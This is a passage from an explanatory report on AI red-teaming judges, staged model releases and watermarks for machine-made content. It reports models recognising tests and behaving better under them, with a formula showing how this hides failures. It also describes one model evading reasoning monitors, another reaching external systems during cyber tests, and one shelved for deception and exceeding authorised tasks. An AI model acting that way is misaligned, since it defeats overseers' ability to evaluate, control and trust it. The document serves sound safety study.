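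To find out how much this matters, the team sent 520 harmful requests to two of Meta's older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, using two kinds of attack. It then had eight automatic judges rate the same replies. For one of the attacks a member of the team labelled all 1,040 replies by hand as well:

| Judge | Success rate against Llama-2 | Success rate against Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
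| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 as the weaker model, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's tool rated Llama-3 as much weaker. The human labels showed hardly any difference between the two.

Some of the disagreement comes from plain error. OpenAI's tool checked each reply without the request and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, much as Zo had reacted to the word "Muslim". The rest comes from different definitions of harm. Asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates. Some judges flagged it for violence, while others treated it as a parody that would mislead nobody. The disagreement is over whether to judge if the text is unsafe in itself or if the model did what the attacker wanted.

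The measured success rate also depends on the scoring rule. One judge rated replies from 1 to 5. The attack succeeded 4.6% of the time if a score of 3 counts as success, but 1.3% of the time if only a 5 counts. Papers in the review used both kinds of rule.

Despite these results, red-teaming can probably still detect big differences between attacks. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, and every one of them rated the other attack far more effective than this one. Small differences and rare failures are harder to measure reliably, and rare failures are what a developer has left to look for once a model resists most attacks. Of the 48 replies that the human annotator considered successful attacks, 39 were among the 112 that the judges disagreed about. The human labels aren't fully reliable either, because they come from one person who couldn't always tell whether a claim about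 an unfamiliar country was false. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criterion, check the judge against a sample labelled by people, and report results from more than one judge.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods rely on a system behaving in use as it did under test. That assumption failed for Tay if it changed by learning from its users. It may also fail for recent language models, even when their weights stay fixed, because they can often distinguish tests from real use.

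*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. In one, it told the researchers it would prefer them to be "honest about what's happening". In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) described more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. According to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

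Recognising a test need not change how a model behaves. If it does, though, the results can be badly off. Suppose that a model recognises a share a of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, and that it fails at a rate f whenever it suspects nothing. The tester will then measure

measured failure rate = (1 − a) · f

If a model's true failure rate is 5%, but it recognises 80% of tests and behaves safely in them, the measured rate is 1%. A new model could look safer than the last one just because it is better at spotting tests. Running more attacks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

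Developers look for test awareness mainly in a model's chain of thought. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. This method detects only what the model writes down, so it gives a lower limit on awareness. Six days after publishing the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company wrote that readers should weigh that absence together with the findings on test awareness and the limits of monitoring. The 2021 guide to releasing chatbots by Dinan and colleagues gave a similar warning that its safety checks could reveal particular errors but never prove that there were none. Test awareness makes the problem worse, because even an error that the tests cover may not show up.

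One way around the problem is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried to forecast misbehaviour with simulations based on its own internal use of Codex, its programming agent. Real requests contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. But they reflect what people have already asked, so they are unlikely to include new exploits, as "repeat after me" was for Tay.

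## Releasing a system in stages

Tests before a launch miss some faults, so developers also try to limit how many people have a system when those faults appear. In a staged release, they make the system available in steps, with larger versions, fuller access or a wider audience at each step, and run checks in between. OpenAI made the practice famous in 2019, when it published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. By then, the makers of synthetic voice and video tools had been deciding for three years how much of their software to release, and had reached very different decisions.

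### Voice and video tools before GPT-2

In 2016 a team of German and American researchers presented Face2Face, which changes a person's facial expressions in a video in real time. They published a paper and a demonstration video but did not release the code. In *Researchers present facial manipulation software* (2016), an interview from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), one of the researchers conceded that the risk of manipulation was high, hoped the publicity would make people more aware of the problem, and announced a doctoral project on detecting fake videos.

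Adobe demonstrated its voice software VoCo in November of that year. VoCo could copy a person's voice from about 20 minutes of speech and make it say whatever the user typed. The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) reported that Adobe described it as a research project and not yet a product. It never went on sale, and it later emerged that Adobe had not meant to release it. Critics had warned about faked recordings, but Adobe isn't known to have given that as its reason, so VoCo is a weak example of a company withholding a tool for safety.

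Five months later, a startup called Lyrebird announced that it could copy a voice from one minute of audio, and drew the opposite conclusion about release. Lyrebird argued on its ethics page for making the technology public so that everyone would know voices could be copied, according to The Next Web (2017). By January 2018, a year before GPT-2, the company was also arguing for staged release, saying it was introducing the technology "incrementally so that society can adapt to it" (The Next Web, 2018). Lyrebird also required users to speak particular phrases, which made it harder to clone the voice of someone who had not agreed.

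Face2Face is a method of faking video whose code was kept private. Three years after it appeared, nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) gives this as a reason why harmful use of it was much less likely. During the same three years, however, the public got "deepfakes" software, which used a different technique and could be run at home. Keeping the Face2Face code private held back that method, but it did not protect the women whose faces appeared in deepfakes videos.

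### Turning the choices into options

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by researchers from several universities, OpenAI and other organisations, discussed whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a finding for security reasons, and suggested several arrangements to study. Researchers could assess the risks before publishing. They could share some results only with organisations that met conditions such as good information security. A provider could also keep a system on its own computers and sell access to it without giving customers the system itself, as companies already did with image recognition.

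The report said that secrecy was unlikely to work by itself, since well-funded attackers could steal code, but that a combination of measures could reduce the risk from less capable people. It also warned researchers against citing misuse when their real motive was competition. The deepfakes episode broke while the report was being written, and the report drew a lesson from it about what platforms can do after a release, rather than about holding back code. Reddit and other sites had probably slowed the tool's spread somewhat by cracking down on the videos and on discussion of the technique.

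Ovadya and Whittlestone, writing in July 2019, complained that people kept arguing over whether to release or not to release. They broke the decision into three questions with many possible answers:

| Question | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| What to release | A running system, source code, training data, a trained model, or only a paper |
| When | At once, after a fixed delay, after regular reviews, when someone else replicates the work, or in versions of increasing power |
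| To whom | The public, people who apply and pass a check, people certified for a safety level, or an informal circle of trusted groups |

Their case for delay rests on what they call the access ratchet. A capability does large-scale damage only after malicious people have noticed it, found a way to use it without too much skill or money, and seen that it benefits them. Each step is hard to undo. A delay slows this progression, even if it can't stop it, and gives others time to build defences.

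Ovadya and Whittlestone's analysis also shows why withholding a tool can backfire. They distinguish the danger of giving someone a tool from the danger of drawing attention to what such a tool could do, and note that a remedy for one may worsen the other. The Face2Face team, for example, publicised the idea behind its tool while withholding the tool itself.

### GPT-2 from February to November 2019

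GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and OpenAI had trained it on text from 8 million web pages. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would publish only a much smaller version. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it was worried about misleading news, impersonation, spam and automated abuse on social media. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

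In May OpenAI gave the plan a name and a purpose. A staged release would give people time to assess the models, discuss what they meant for society, and evaluate the effects after each step. The four steps were as follows, with the sizes as OpenAI later recounted them:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What came with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
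| May | 355 million | About 250,000 text samples from each version of every size; partners got access to the two larger models |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased systems |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector, and a document describing the model's known problems |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon others were likely to build the same thing, and whether anyone was misusing the version already released. It judged that many groups could already train something close to the 355-million-parameter version. In its August update, OpenAI named four university partners. Cornell studied how readily people believe generated text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and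 the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise generated text after someone had fine-tuned the model on a new subject.

Researchers at Cornell first found that 72% of people in one group considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote that such findings made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models" in the same post that announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version.

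By November Cornell had scores out of 10 for three of the sizes: 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small increase at the last step made it more inclined to publish. A weakness of this reasoning is that each size was judged only against the one before it. The step from 355 million to 774 million had added 0.65 points, more than three times as much as the last step, and a series of small increases can add up to a large one that nobody has assessed as a whole.

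Researchers at Middlebury had tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that the model could be misused. OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It admitted that it could not know about every threat.

In August OpenAI had written that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan to release the rest, but it did not say what finding would be enough. Other developers then published larger models, which removed much of the reason for waiting. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". People did carry out and publish studies between the steps, but it is hard to tell whether any plausible result would have stopped the release.

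### Where OpenAI got the idea

The February announcement mentions deepfakes, along with "earlier results on synthetic imagery, audio, and video", as part of the same danger. It cites biotechnology and computer security as precedents, because researchers in those fields had long argued over when to publish, but it names no voice or video tool that anyone had withheld. It describes the limited release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a manufacturer about a flaw and allowing time for a repair before telling the public.

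Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who all signed the announcement, had worked on the 2018 report, which recommended borrowing from computer security. OpenAI's August timeline lists a paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone that discusses Face2Face and Lyrebird, but it appeared five months after the first stage of the release. The documents therefore trace staged release to computer security, not to the earlier media tools. It counts as rediscovered with respect to those tools, although Lyrebird had already made nearly the same argument in public.

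### Was it worth doing?

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) recalled that some researchers called the decision a sensible precaution and others a publicity stunt. OpenAI itself gave the sceptics some support by reporting that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text only about half the time on familiar subjects, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Lowe (2019), who disclosed an internship at OpenAI, discussed the accusation of hype in *OpenAI's GPT-2* but thought it was more important to consider how the field should handle misuse of its research.

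Critics also compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had made it easy to fake pictures without destroying the press. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fakes had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Neither side had much evidence about GPT-2 in particular. The lack of observed misuse in the following months is weak evidence for the critics' view, because generated spam that works is hard to recognise as generated. The announcement also had a drawback that the Photoshop comparison leaves out, because in presenting the model as too risky to publish, OpenAI told a very large audience what it might be good for.

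The objection that others could rebuild the model proved largely correct. OpenAI had foreseen it in February and replied that its approach would at least limit who did so first. By August it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling built their own version, as *How to Share Dangerous AI* recounts. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000 and published the model. The full model was therefore out of public reach for about six months rather than nine.

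Yet several groups that could release a large model chose to wait. OpenAI lists the software company Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, another text generator, among those that took a similar staged approach. The Israeli startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its generator. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "defector problem" for the opposite case, in which one group ignores an agreement that others keep. In 2019 more groups held back than a strict version of that argument would imply, but a single release was enough to end the effect of their restraint.

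Other researchers objected that withholding the code and training details kept them from checking OpenAI's results and would leave a few companies in control of how the technology developed. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the website of the teaching group fast.ai, set out a case for release because few people had argued for it carefully, without claiming that OpenAI was wrong. OpenAI responded by sharing the larger models with partners.

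In partnerships, the developer chooses who examines its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that outside auditors may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets a model early. The board would address the conflict of interest and reveal a wider range of uses, since a company is unlikely to think of every group worth asking.

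*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) argued that strong generators should be made public rather than withheld, because defenders need them. The paper introduced Grover, which writes a news article to fit a headline. People found its disinformation more trustworthy than disinformation written by humans. The best existing detectors could tell Grover's articles from real news with 73% accuracy, while a detector made from Grover reached 92%.

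The result supports giving defenders access more clearly than it supports giving everyone access. A social network could run a detector built from Grover without the public having the generator, and OpenAI made its GPT-2 detector by training a different model on samples of GPT-2's text. The Grover team also withheld its large versions at first, and Zellers later described how hard it was to check whether the people requesting them were malicious. According to Ovadya and Whittlestone, researchers in this position often resorted to looking applicants up on Google.

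### Access that a developer can withdraw

OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its leading models with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2. From June 2020, approved customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and got text back. The company said that income from the service would pay for research and that few people could run so large a model themselves. Its safety reason was that it could change or end access if harmful uses appeared, which is impossible once people have copies of the weights. OpenAI kept a waiting list for access until November 2021.

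The 2018 report had proposed this arrangement, modelled on existing services for image recognition and sentiment analysis. Brundage, Clark and Amodei were all at OpenAI when it launched the service. Hosted access therefore seems more likely than the staged release of GPT-2 to have come from older AI systems, although those older services kept their models in-house to make money. OpenAI clearly had that motive too, and the report had warned about this mix of commercial and safety motives.

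Hosting and staging depend on keeping the weights secret. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, who had been first author of OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, cites this leak to show that a staged release needs protection against leaks. It also notes that serious research on a system's effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so 12 days would have left little time to learn about Stable Diffusion's effects.

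Meta released Galactica to everyone at once in November 2022. It had trained the model on scientific papers and other reference material, and presented it as a tool for summarising research and writing articles. Users quickly got it to produce convincing nonsense, including an encyclopaedia entry on the history of bears in space. Meta closed the public demonstration after three days but left the weights available for download, although it could not supervise how people used them. A small trial might have revealed the problem, but it would have helped only if Meta had acted on the results. Microsoft failed to do so after its early trial of Bing's chatbot.

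In February 2023 Meta was more careful with LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply for access, which Meta granted case by case for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then many people had them. In 2019, copies of the undressing app DeepNude had likewise kept circulating after its creator withdrew it.

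Meta had limited who could get LLaMA but not which sizes they could get, so the leak exposed the largest model along with the smallest. OpenAI had also let outsiders use its unreleased GPT-2 models, but it had far fewer partners, and no leak is on record. The 2018 report had recommended that recipients have effective information security. Meta has not described any such requirement for LLaMA, though it may have had one that it didn't publish. If it had none, the leak would be a strong candidate for a forgotten lesson.

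Five months later Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to use. It justified dropping restricted access by arguing that openness spreads the benefits and lets more people find and fix faults. Many developers have since published their weights too, and the best downloadable models now trail the leading hosted ones by only some months.

Developers who release a model openly have one chance to check it, just before publication. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, gpt-oss, for further safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers then tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and computer hacking. The tuned version remained less capable than OpenAI's best hosted model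 of the time, and the company published the untuned version in August. Middlebury had tested GPT-2 in a similar way in 2019, when OpenAI said that its partners' findings would count in its decision on the full model.

### Tiers of access in 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave a handful of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic considered the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. On 9 June it released two products built on one updated model, Claude Mythos 5 for selected groups and Claude Fable 5 for the general public. *Behold Mythos!* explains that the two are identical except that Fable limits what its users can do. These limits prevent ordinary users from getting help with hacking infrastructure or with sensitive biology. Anthropic said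 that without them people could misuse the model's skill in areas such as cybersecurity, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*.

Anthropic shares the main reasoning behind GPT-2's staged release, that delaying general access gives people time to prepare. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who signed the GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI spent the months between steps watching for misuse, then published a larger model of the same kind without restraints. Anthropic instead used the delay to add restraints for most users while keeping the model's ability. This approach is closer to Ovadya and Whittlestone's safety levels, under which applicants who pass a check get more access.

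The old complaint about outsiders still applies, in a new form. If Fable refuses a biologist's legitimate question, the biologist must apply for access to Mythos or go without an answer. Anthropic later made a change to Fable 5's biology safeguards that "substantially reduces false positives", according to its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Because the model runs on Anthropic's own service, the company could make such a change for every user at once.

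The United States government has also influenced these decisions. A June 2026 executive order asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department then used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

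These episodes resemble staged releases, but it is difficult to say whether they share the same reasoning. GPT-2's stages came with published studies, however inconclusive. In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose how its framework worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the government checks before it agrees to a wider release. The withdrawal shows that a hosted model can be recalled, which nobody could have done with GPT-2 or LLaMA.

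OpenAI now begins its safety checks earlier. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it assumed that a model on its own computers could do no harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one review before a model passes from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to the public.

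OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources described more deception and a tendency to exceed authorised tasks. OpenAI shelved Astra because of the model's own behaviour, whereas it had delayed GPT-2 because of what people might do with it. The Astra case is still better evidence of a working check than anything in the GPT-2 record, because the test results changed what the company released.

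### Did waiting reduce harm?

There is no way to know whether delaying the full GPT-2 model prevented misuse. OpenAI found little misuse while it withheld the model, but this could be because the delay worked, the model was never very dangerous, or the misuse went unnoticed. It would also be hard to learn much by comparing misuse before and after the LLaMA leak, which suddenly changed access from restricted to general. Other capable models came out in the same months, so a rise in generated spam or fraud couldn't easily be attributed to LLaMA.

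The evidence about how people used the time is better. During the nine months of GPT-2's staged release, researchers published studies of its persuasiveness, its biases and its use for propaganda, and OpenAI supplied data for research on detection. In April 2026 Anthropic had no safeguards it considered adequate, and by June it had released a public product with safeguards in place. Neither case proves that anyone escaped harm, but in both, people did work that a developer would otherwise have had to do after the public had the model.

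How much a delay can achieve also depends on what other developers release. The Brown students cut GPT-2's delay by about a third by publishing their own version. If a company holds back a hosted model today, the delay is useful only until someone publishes comparable weights. After that, the company's filters and application forms protect only against people who don't know where to download those weights.

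## Watermarks and detectors for machine-made content

However carefully a developer releases a generator, its output soon turns up where nobody knows a machine made it. A developer can prepare for this by adding a watermark, a signal in the output that software can recognise later. Without one, a detector has to rely on traces the generator left by accident. Google watermarked machine translations in an experiment in 2011. Fifteen years later, European law made developers mark the output of language models, and their watermarks still work in much the same way. Tests for these watermarks can also flag human writing more often than their formulas predict, a fault Google had already measured in the 2011 experiment.

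### Google's watermark for translations

Google's translation system learned partly from web pages that existed in two languages, but many of those pages were machine translations. *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, 2011) traced 50.6% of the Tagalog material in one collection of such pages to translation software, along with 44.5% of the Hindi and 41.9% of the Galician. A system trained on these pages would learn earlier systems' mistakes. The team wanted Google to recognise its own translations on the web and leave them out of its training data.

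The system produced 100 candidate translations of each sentence, and several were often about equally good. A secret hash function, which turns any text into a fixed but random-looking string of 0s and 1s, gave each candidate its own bits. The system then favoured candidates with many 1s. Unmarked text should have about as many 1s as 0s, so the chance that it has at least x 1s among n bits is

p = [C(n, x) + C(n, x + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

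Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i bits out of n. A document with 60 ones among 100 bits has a p of about 0.03. The team called a document watermarked if p was below 0.05, so it expected to flag 5% of unmarked text by mistake.

Always choosing the candidate with the most 1s would sometimes mean choosing a poor translation. The better versions therefore scored each candidate by

λ · gain − (1 − λ) · loss

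where gain is the strength of the watermark, loss is the estimated drop in quality, and λ sets the balance. The team was willing to lose 0.2 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. At that price, the test recognised 85% of the watermarked French text and more than 90% of the Arabic, Hindi and Turkish.

These figures are for hashing whole sentences, where changing one word scrambles all of a sentence's bits. To make the watermark survive small edits, the team also tried hashing every run of three to five words separately, which lowered the share of French text recognised to 77%.

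A watermark based on hashes of single words would have survived editing even better, but it flagged far too much unmarked text. A hash function always gives the same word the same bits, so if a very common word happens to produce 1s, any text that uses it a lot looks watermarked. Runs of three to five words repeat less often, and hashing them flagged between 3.5% and 7.5% of unmarked text, depending on the language, which is close to the expected 5%.

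An error rate of 5% did little harm here, because a page flagged by mistake meant only one fewer page to train on. The idea seems to have circulated mainly among people with the same problem. Several of the papers that cite Venugopal and colleagues are about collecting and filtering translation data.

### Fingerprints in generated images

Image generators turned out to leave unplanned marks on their output. *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018), by Francesco Marra and others, started from a method for tracing photographs. Tiny manufacturing flaws in a camera's sensor leave the same faint pattern on every picture it takes. A GAN passes every image through the same series of filters, which might leave a pattern too.

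To find the pattern, the researchers removed the visible scene from each image with a noise-reducing filter f and kept what was left:

rᵢ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ)

They then averaged these residuals over many images from one GAN. Averaging cancels out the parts that vary randomly from image to image and keeps any pattern the images share. With 512 images, the random parts are about 23 times (the square root of 512) weaker than in a single image. Each GAN they tested had its own stable pattern, so they could trace a new image to its GAN by finding the pattern that best matched the image's residual.

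*Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes how Yu and others extended this work by training a network to learn the fingerprints. They found that even two GANs with the same design, trained from different random starting weights, left patterns that the network could tell apart.

A generator's accidental fingerprint is of limited use, because investigators need sample images from the generator to recognise its work, and the pattern changes with the next version. In 2021 Ning Yu, Sahar Abdelnabi, Mario Fritz and a colleague created a deliberate fingerprint. They hid a code in every training image, and a GAN trained on those images reproduced the code in the pictures it made. The watermark was part of the model's weights, so anyone who downloaded the model would produce marked images without running extra software.

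Abdelnabi and Fritz also built a text watermark around the same time, using transformers, so some of the same people worked on watermarks for both kinds of generator. Their text system altered existing sentences, whereas today's language-model watermarks are applied as the model generates each word.

### Green and red words

The best-known watermark of that kind comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before the model picks each token, a program hashes the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, and the model samples as usual.

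With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. If the two lists were equally likely before, the model now picks a green token 88% of the time. The watermark hardly affects a word that is almost certain. If "Obama" is on the red list and had a 99.9% probability after "Barack", its probability stays above 99%.

To check a text, a tester needs the hash function but not the model. The tester works out the colour of every token, counts the green ones and calculates

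z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens checked, g is the number that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should have about γT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance deviation from that number. Suppose a 200-token text has 140 green tokens and γ is 0.5. Then z = (140 − 100) / √50, or about 5.7. If each token in unmarked text were an independent coin toss, a score this high would occur about once in 100 million texts.

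Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which in theory flags 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. In one test with δ = 2, that threshold caught 98.4% of the watermarked texts of about 200 tokens. None of their runs wrongly flagged more than one human text, but each run included about 500, far too few to confirm a rate of 3 in 100,000.

The watermarked texts that escaped detection were mostly predictable ones, such as lists of dates or passages the model had memorised, because predictable text leaves few word choices that can carry a watermark.

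#### Did the method come from the older systems?

Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite the 2011 translation paper in a list of "rule-based" watermarks that alter grammar or swap synonyms. That description doesn't fit, because Google's system used a hash to choose among its own candidate translations and needed no rules about any particular language. Their 2023 paper doesn't mention that the earlier one had already combined a hash, a biased choice and a count. The citation proves that the team knew of the work, but not that they took the method from it.

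Kirchenbauer and colleagues discuss in more detail a 2017 method by Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki for hiding secret messages in text written by an LSTM. The program divided the vocabulary at random into sets, each standing for a few bits of the message, and let the network use only words from the set that matched the next bits. Kirchenbauer and colleagues object that this leaves the network too few words at each step. The first version of their watermark also banned words, ruling out half the vocabulary at each step, but the final version allows every word and favors those in the other half.

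This report therefore counts the random division of the vocabulary as inherited from a recurrent network, but the evidence is modest because the team compares its method with the older one and never says it started there. The hash-and-count test is a rediscovery. Jakob Uszkoreit, who worked on the 2011 paper, later helped invent the transformer, but no known document connects him with a watermark for language models.

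### Watermarks that leave the odds alone

A green list changes how often the model uses particular words. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working with OpenAI, proposed a method in 2022 that avoids this. A key and the preceding words give every candidate token i a random-looking number uᵢ between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token with the largest value of

uᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave it. Averaged over all possible keys, token i wins with probability exactly pᵢ. The winners tend to have high values of u, which is what the detector looks for. A drawback is that the same preceding words always lead to the same choice, so the text can become repetitive.

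Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, chooses each word through a tournament. The program samples several candidates from the model's probabilities, and a watermarking key gives each word a random-looking score. Candidates compete in pairs, the higher-scoring one advances, and ties are broken at random.

Suppose that "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and that the key gives each word a score of 0 or 1. A one-round tournament draws two candidates and keeps the one with the higher score. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "grey" wins only if both draws are "grey", so "overcast" wins 75% of the time. Another key would reverse the scores, so the odds stay even when averaged across keys. But the chosen words have an average score of 0.625, against 0.5 in unmarked text, and that difference adds up over a long passage.

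DeepMind tried the watermark on about 20 million Gemini responses to real users. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked responses, and neither did the judgements of people who compared the two side by side. This is good evidence that ordinary users don't notice a difference, though averages could hide a small loss of quality on an unusual task.

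### Detectors that rely on accidental traces

Many generators add no watermark, and people can remove watermarks, so researchers have also built detectors that don't need one. In 2020 Wang and colleagues trained a detector on images from a single GAN. It could also recognise images from most of the ten other generators they tried, provided they blurred and compressed some of the training images first. In the paper's title, they described such images as "surprisingly easy to spot... for now". In 2023 Ojha, Li and Lee found that a detector trained on GAN images did badly on images from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, because it had learned to look for traces of GANs and classified everything else as real.

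Facebook and several partners found a similar weakness in video with their Deepfake Detection Challenge, which drew more than 2,000 participants and ended in June 2020. The best entry on the public test set classified 82.56% of the videos correctly, but the winning entry classified only 65.18% correctly on videos that the contestants had never seen.

In 2021, before NVIDIA published the code of its image generator StyleGAN3, it gave sample images to forensic researchers in a US military research programme so that they could test their detectors. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-2, publishing samples of its text while it released the model in stages.

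For text, the Giant Language Model Test Room (GLTR) relied on how GPT-2 was usually run. Programs often limited its output to the words it ranked as most likely, whereas people sometimes use an unexpected one. GLTR coloured each word by its rank in the model's predictions. In a small 2019 study, the colours raised the share of fake texts that people could spot from 54% to 72%.

The detector that OpenAI released with the full GPT-2 recognised about 95% of that model's text, but OpenAI warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI released a classifier meant to recognise text from many models. According to Digital Trends, it needed at least 1,000 characters. OpenAI reported that it caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July. Tom's Hardware attributes the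 withdrawal to the low detection rate and the false alarms.

Fairoze, Garg and Jha explain why such detectors tend to become less effective. Developers train generators to produce realistic content, so a better generator leaves fewer of the differences that a detector depends on. This doesn't always hold, since a newer model can introduce new patterns. Anthropic mentions that AI models overuse the word "quietly", for instance, and commercial detectors look for such patterns. But a detector has to learn them again for each new model.

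OpenAI warned about this limit in 2019 and again in 2023, but the people who used detectors to judge students had to learn it for themselves.

### Why a small error rate produces wrong accusations

As with Perspective's toxicity scores, what a flagged essay means for a school depends on how common machine-written essays are. If a share b of the essays are machine-written, and the detector catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of accusations that are wrong is

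f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + d·b)

The second of the three tools in the table is textGrain, a watermark that OpenAI introduced in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the watermark is detected in about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%.

| Tool | Half the essays are machine-written | One in ten | One in fifty |
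|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 26% of accusations wrong | 76% | 94% |
| textGrain, if it meets its target | 1% | 10% | 38% |
| Green list at z = 4, if the theory holds | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.15% |

If a school checks 10,000 essays and one in fifty is machine-written, textGrain's rates would lead to 160 correct accusations and 98 wrong ones. Each student's risk of being wrongly accused grows with repeated checks. At an error rate of 1%, a student who hands in 40 honest essays has a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

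#### The dispute over non-native writers

The errors may also affect some people more than others. In 2023 Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they flagged hardly any essays by American schoolchildren. Liang's team thought this happened because the detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people who know fewer words write more predictably. When the team used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

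In 2024, however, researchers at ETS, the company behind that test, found no bias against non-native writers in detectors they had trained on a large set of essays from the GRE, an American exam for graduate study. The two results are compatible. A detector trained on the kind of writing it will judge can apparently avoid the problem, but the ETS study doesn't show that a general-purpose detector bought by a school would also avoid it.

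Kirchenbauer and colleagues offered their watermark as a solution, since in theory it produces hardly any false positives "regardless of the writing patterns of any given human". But even a perfect watermark could disadvantage non-native speakers. Someone who writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it would hand in fully marked text, because Claude chose every word. The watermark would correctly show where the words came from, but not whose ideas they express.

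### The 2011 error returns

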